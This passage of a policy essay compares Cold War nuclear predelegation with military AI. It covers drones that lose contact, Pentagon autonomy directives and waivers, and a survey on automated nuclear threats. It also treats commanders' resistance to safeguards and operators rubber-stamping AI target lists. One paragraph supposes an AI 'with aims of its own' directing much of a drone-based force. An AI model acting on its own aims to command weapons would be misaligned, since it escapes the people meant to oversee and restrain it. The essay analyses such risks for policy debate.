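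This supports the prediction that lost communications push authority downwards, but the drone has much less authority than the Pacific officers did. The pilot chose the target moments earlier and the software only completes the attack, whereas an officer cut off from Hawaii would have had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons at all. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that attacks only targets selected by an operator counts as semi-autonomous, so it normally does not need the senior review.

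American policy was also stricter about lost contact than some of the nuclear instructions were. Under the 2012 text, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact, it could not choose a target that an operator had not already selected. The Atlantic commander's instructions let him treat lost contact as a sign of attack, which widened what he was allowed to do.

The harder case is a drone that loses both its link and its target. It can crash, return, or search for something else to attack. Searching is clearly useful militarily, but the drone would then be selecting its own target rather than attacking one a person chose. Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues (2025) warn that the spread of AI-powered weapons could erode human oversight, and in this case that could happen in small technical steps.

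But armies can also make the link more reliable. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. Better communications likewise made nuclear predelegation less necessary, according to Mackenzie Knight-Boyle. Lost contact creates pressure to delegate, and the pressure is greater when a more reliable link would cost more.

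### Training ahead of policy

Minuteman crews rehearsed launch on warning in the early 1970s, years before the option is known to have entered the war plan. The closest current parallel is the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November 2026 set deadlines of 4 December for telling the armed services to create career fields for robotics and 31 December for conferring with Congress about the command's proposed powers.

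A new combatant command requires a law, but the services were to begin building its workforce before Congress had passed one. According to the memorandum, if Congress did not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Strategic Air Command planners did something similar in 1968, when they prepared checklists for a doctrine they thought politically unacceptable at the time. The parallel is limited, because Hegseth had announced the command publicly in September, and a career in robotics may mean repairing drones rather than learning to let them choose targets.

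Changes in targeting doctrine fit the prediction more closely. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language story, relays Western press reports about an internal Pentagon document. The revised doctrine reportedly states that humans initiate actions under current rules, but that the military may move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control, and that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik is Russian state media and unreliable on American intentions, but the story quotes a Joint Chiefs spokesman defending the revision as the product of years of study, so the document probably exists.

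Some officers are also working out how to use such weapons. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), which the Army War College published in January, sets out principles for employing lethal autonomous weapons, though these are one author's views and not doctrine.

With Directive 3000.09, by contrast, policy came well before practice. The Pentagon published the directive in 2012, permitting autonomous weapons under conditions, and a decade later nobody had applied for the review it required. The nuclear pattern, in which practice came before policy, may be more likely when a capability is politically embarrassing, as launch on warning was, and less likely when officials think they can defend it in public.

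### Secrecy and the public rule

In 1964 Lyndon Johnson told voters that he alone controlled nuclear use, although secret instructions allowed others to order it in some circumstances. The Pentagon has published its rule on autonomous weapons but is reluctant to discuss how it applies it. DefenseScoop asked repeatedly about the new reviews during 2023 and got little in reply. In June 2026 it still found the department "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the reviews had covered.

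The Pentagon once said that no programme had been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon was autonomous and lethal enough to qualify, or that the deputy secretary had waived the review, which the directive allows "in cases of urgent military need". Later statements were more ambiguous. Nothing released so far shows that officials have granted waivers in secret, but if they have, the public rule could stay unchanged while practice changed, much as happened with presidential control in the 1960s.

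Officials may not need secrecy if their public wording is loose enough. In a November 2023 speech quoted by Hill and Gerras, two professors at the Army War College, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force". A person can be responsible for a weapon without choosing its targets or knowing what they are, so Hicks's statement, unlike Johnson's false claim, could remain true after a great deal of control had passed to machines.

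The United States has also been more open about military AI than the nuclear record would suggest. In War on the Rocks in 2024, Scharre and Depp called it "extremely transparent" about its policies on military AI. Trump publicly ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. In the same month, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, senators were working on a defence bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill did not spell out what human judgement would involve, but Congress was debating the policy while it was changing, which it never had a chance to do with Eisenhower's instructions.

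### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

Speed and lost communications are defensive reasons for reducing human control. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested an aggressive reason, which is to make nuclear threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. In a game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer makes a similar commitment, since a computer will not hold back because of the consequences unless someone has programmed it to.

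Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin warned that Russia would fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Respondents learned in both versions that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. In the automated version, they also learned that the system was switched on.

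The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, about 400 for each version. A second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024 removed the sentences stating outright whether Putin or a computer would have the final say, which made the contrast less stark. In October 2024 the researchers put the second study's wording to 117 members of Parliament (MPs). Because so few MPs were available, each answered questions about both versions, in random order. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the threat Putin controlled.

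| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

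In the 2023 study, 20% of the public strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the non-automated version. But between 42% and 47% supported defying the threat in either version. Automating the threat did not significantly raise support for military spending or reduce support for nuclear disarmament, so it had fewer drawbacks for the threatening state than the researchers had expected.

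The MPs' answers only partly fit the theory that automation makes opponents back down by making a threat more believable. The MPs were less willing to defy an automated threat, but they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, neither of which the study tested. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters because an automated threat was unprecedented.

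The result for MPs is also fragile. Nine points among 117 people is a net shift of about ten MPs. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would still arise about 2% of the time. Because the researchers compared three outcomes, a strict correction would require a figure below about 1.7%, which the result narrowly misses. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz summarised the work by saying that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down", but the claim about credibility holds for the public and not for the MPs.

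An earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's paper includes a third condition, in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. Compared with that vague warning, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control raised MPs' opposition to defying him by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat added another 0.18. Making the threat explicit therefore had about twice the effect of automating it, and did not require Putin to give up control.

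A real government would also have to convince its enemy that the system existed and was on, whereas in the survey's scenario intelligence agencies confirmed this. The survey measured how targets respond, not whether leaders would want such a system. It identifies a plausible motive for automation, but Soviet planners rejected an automatic mode in the 1980s, which suggests that leaders can recognise the motive and still decline to automate.

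### Which safeguards commanders accept

The main reason to doubt that leaders will hand control to machines is that they usually want to keep it for themselves. Soviet officials kept human officers in the Perimeter launch system, Eisenhower narrowed the drafts of his predelegation instructions, and later presidents added coded locks to weapons and took bombers off alert. These decisions count against the prediction that control over AI will loosen steadily.

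Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, offers part of an explanation by sorting nuclear safeguards according to whom they restrain. Some, such as coded authentication, ensure that forces act only on genuine orders. Others limit how much of the force a hacked or disloyal unit can reach. Commanders have good reason to want both kinds, because both protect their own control. Torges argues that commanders resist any check on the orders themselves, such as a second signature or a subordinate's right to refuse an unlawful command.

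Much of the nuclear record fits Torges's argument. Kennedy ordered coded locks on nuclear weapons, which strengthened his own control, and officers resisted the locks because they restrained officers. No American president has accepted a rule requiring someone else's consent to a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union was an exception, since its leader probably could not enable a launch alone. The argument may therefore apply best to countries where one person already holds the authority and would have to give some of it up.

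Automation could also remove an informal check that armies have always had on bad orders. The people who receive such orders can question, delay or refuse them. Torges points to aircraft that direct several autonomous drones in place of human wingmen, and to larger drones that could turn a general instruction into individual attacks for a whole swarm. If machines replaced people at each level, one hacked system, one treacherous official or one AI with aims of its own could direct a large part of the force. Perimeter already worked a little like this, since its signal could launch missiles without any action by their crews.

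The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fits Torges's account. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026 it took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. Those safeguards would have restricted what a commander could order without protecting the commander's control.

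The armed forces once had a similar dispute with the Atomic Energy Commission over custody of the bombs, and eventually won it, even though the commission answered to the president and had legal backing. A company is in a weaker position because it has only its contract, and the Pentagon can look for another supplier.

### How far the comparison holds

Only a handful of governments might ever face a decision to use nuclear weapons, and perhaps only once, whereas officers make decisions involving military AI all day, with software that companies sell widely. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that the time available for nuclear decisions also varies, from minutes under launch on warning to days or weeks in other situations. Comparisons with launch on warning therefore apply mainly to AI decisions made under severe time pressure.

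Frequent decisions weaken human control, a problem that barely appears in the nuclear cases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation contrasts Stanislav Petrov, who had one alarm to consider, with an operator asked to approve a thousand targets in a day, and calls the second job "rubber-stamping". Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, who spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that pace, one person could approve a thousand targets in under six hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 21 eight-hour shifts.

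Hill and Gerras expect officers in this position to approve recommendations in batches, defer to the machine or change its settings without permission. The result would be at best "an illusion of human control". They conclude that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. That does not follow, because a military could instead accept fewer attacks, but they describe the pressure convincingly. The officers who dismissed false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 knew that a real attack was very unlikely, whereas someone checking targets expects most of them to be genuine and so has less reason to look closely at each one.

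Frequent use does give AI one advantage over nuclear warning systems, because a military that uses AI every day can count its errors and correct them if it investigates them honestly. A mistake with a conventional weapon also usually does far less damage than a nuclear launch would, unless it starts or widens a war between nuclear powers. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that AI advice can cause unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control". The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* notes that diplomacy on autonomous weapons has focused much less on nuclear risks.

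The prediction about fast attacks holds up best despite these differences. Cheap drones and automated hacking make such attacks more common than bomber raids ever were and give many more countries a reason to automate their defences. The prediction about lost communications also holds because jamming is routine, but it is narrower because each drone needs only enough authority to finish its own attack. The difference from predelegation will shrink if a military sends large numbers of drones to search an area while out of contact with their operators.

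Training is a less useful guide to how a military will use AI than it was to launch on warning. Missile crews carried out launch on warning only in drills, so the drills showed what the military was preparing to do. With AI, units can buy or adapt commercial software and make it part of their routine, sometimes before anyone has written a training course. Daily use may therefore commit a military to a practice more firmly than drills did.

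The prediction about secrecy changes most when applied to AI. Governments would find it hard to hide a general change in practice for decades, because suppliers, thousands of users and the people under attack can all see parts of it. But governments can still conceal particular waivers, error rates and the time operators spend on each decision, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether human control is meaningful.

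The older record applies more directly to the possible use of AI in nuclear launch decisions, because those decisions are still rare and belong to few governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground to rivals. Such a state would fear losing its forces, the same fear that drove earlier loosening of control, and would also have the motive to bluff that Schwartz and Horowitz studied. It could instead buy forces that can survive an attack, as McNamara preferred in the 1960s, but only if it could afford them.
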